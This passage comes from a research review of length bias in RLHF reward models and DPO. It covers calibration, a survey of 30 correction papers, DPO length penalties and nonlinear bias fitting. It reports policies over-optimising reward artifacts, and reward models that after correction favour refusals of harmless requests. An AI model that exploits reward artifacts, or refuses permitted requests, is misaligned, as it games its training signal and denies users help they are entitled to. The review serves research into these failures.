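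These results don't show substitution, because nobody measured whether the chosen answers had become more confident or changed in other ways. The effects on win rates were also small, and the calibration settings were not tuned for each reward model. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the paper that introduced calibration reported much better results in training, where DPO on the calibrated scores raised length-adjusted win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points.

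The comparison isn't independent either. Three of the five researchers also worked on null-space projection, and the averages match those Fein and colleagues reported.

### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in reward models or DPO. None measured enough to show that a correction had worked without increasing another artifact.

- In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Two of the five, the papers on calibration and null-space projection, are in this group because of the best-of-n tests above.
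- Twelve reported better answers after the correction but did not check a full list of other artifacts. They include *ODIN*, RRM and Crome.
- The other thirteen did not measure how the correction itself affected the quality of a policy's answers.

No paper in the survey measured how confident the trained policy had become. When researchers measured something besides length and quality, the changes were sometimes small. For example, best-of-n selection with Crome produced refusals of harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than selection with an ordinary reward model.

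*Patterning in Practice* found a larger side effect when it reduced the weight of some training pairs to make a reward model less sensitive to style. The reward model's accuracy on the easy version of one safety test fell by 44 points. The researchers traced this to pairs in which people had preferred a long, helpful answer to a short refusal. With less weight on those pairs, the reward model was more likely to favour refusals of harmless requests. It may have begun to rely on refusal as a new artifact, or the correction may have removed a useful signal from length. No policy was trained on the reward model, so the effect on a policy's behaviour is unknown.

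A paper that falls short of the survey's demanding standard hasn't necessarily failed. The twelve papers that reported better answers are evidence that corrections can help overall, even if some also had side effects. Bu et al. (2025), one of the surveyed papers, shows how much the method matters. Balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers produced a policy that won 25% of comparisons with the ordinary one and lost 45%. Letting the weight on length vary with the prompt produced a policy that won 37% and lost 28%, and its answers were still shorter than the ordinary policy's.

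### Length penalties in DPO

DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a length penalty, so the penalty has to go into the loss. Park, Rafailov and colleagues did this in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). Their loss for each pair is

−log σ(β · (log ratio of chosen − log ratio of rejected) + α · (length of chosen − length of rejected)),

where the log ratios are those in DPO's implicit reward and α sets the penalty per token.

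The length term accounts for part of each label, so the policy has less to learn from pairs in which people chose the longer answer. Suppose α is 0.01 and the two answers differ by 100 tokens. At the start of training, ordinary DPO has a loss of 0.69 whichever answer people chose. With the length term, the loss is 0.31 if they chose the longer answer and 1.31 if they chose the shorter one. Other things being equal, the policy's first update is about 2.7 times as strong when they chose the shorter answer as when they chose the longer one. If training reached the best possible policy, the result would be the same as subtracting α points per token from DPO's implicit reward.

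The penalty shortened answers but did not remove the link between length and implicit reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that in 11 of 12 settings with a penalty, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in implicit reward across the policy's own answers. These percentages don't show whether the policy favoured longer or shorter answers, so the penalty itself could have caused some of the remaining link.

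The effect on quality was mixed. On Reddit summaries with β at 0.05, GPT-4 preferred the ordinary DPO model's summaries to the reference ones about 56% of the time, and this fell to about 45% with the penalty. Park and colleagues described the drop as not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Each setting had only one training run, and the changes at other values of β and on Anthropic's data were within the margin of error. GPT-4 may also have preferred the ordinary model's summaries partly because they were longer.

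Rafailov and colleagues, including Park, used this penalty and found that DPO still over-optimised. They add that the penalty might make the problem worse. This fits substitution, but they did not show that the penalty made the policy use other features more.

### Fitting the correction to the bias

Some of the harm from length penalties may come from subtracting a fixed amount for every extra token, since a reward model's preference for length may not be constant. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that scores rose steadily with length among short answers, levelled off among longer ones, and sometimes fell slightly among the longest. A fixed penalty large enough to correct the scores of short answers would therefore penalise long ones too much.

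The method first trains an ordinary reward model, then trains a small network to predict the reward model's scores from length alone. The two then alternate, each training for eight steps at a time. The reward model learns to fit the preference labels while reducing the correlation between its scores and the network's predictions, and the network learns to predict any remaining effect of length. This lets the method correct for nonlinear effects of length.

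Zhao and colleagues tested the corrected reward model with best-of-8 and DPO, using Qwen and Gemma models. Across the seven reported settings, including some with GRPO, length-adjusted win rates rose and answers became shorter. The reward model's accuracy on preference labels changed by less than one percentage point. The DPO policies also improved on MT-Bench and on an instruction-following test.

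This is the best evidence here that a developer can reduce length bias without an obvious loss of quality. But the tests did not measure the two things that changed in the GRPO experiment, stated confidence and how well the policy recalled facts.
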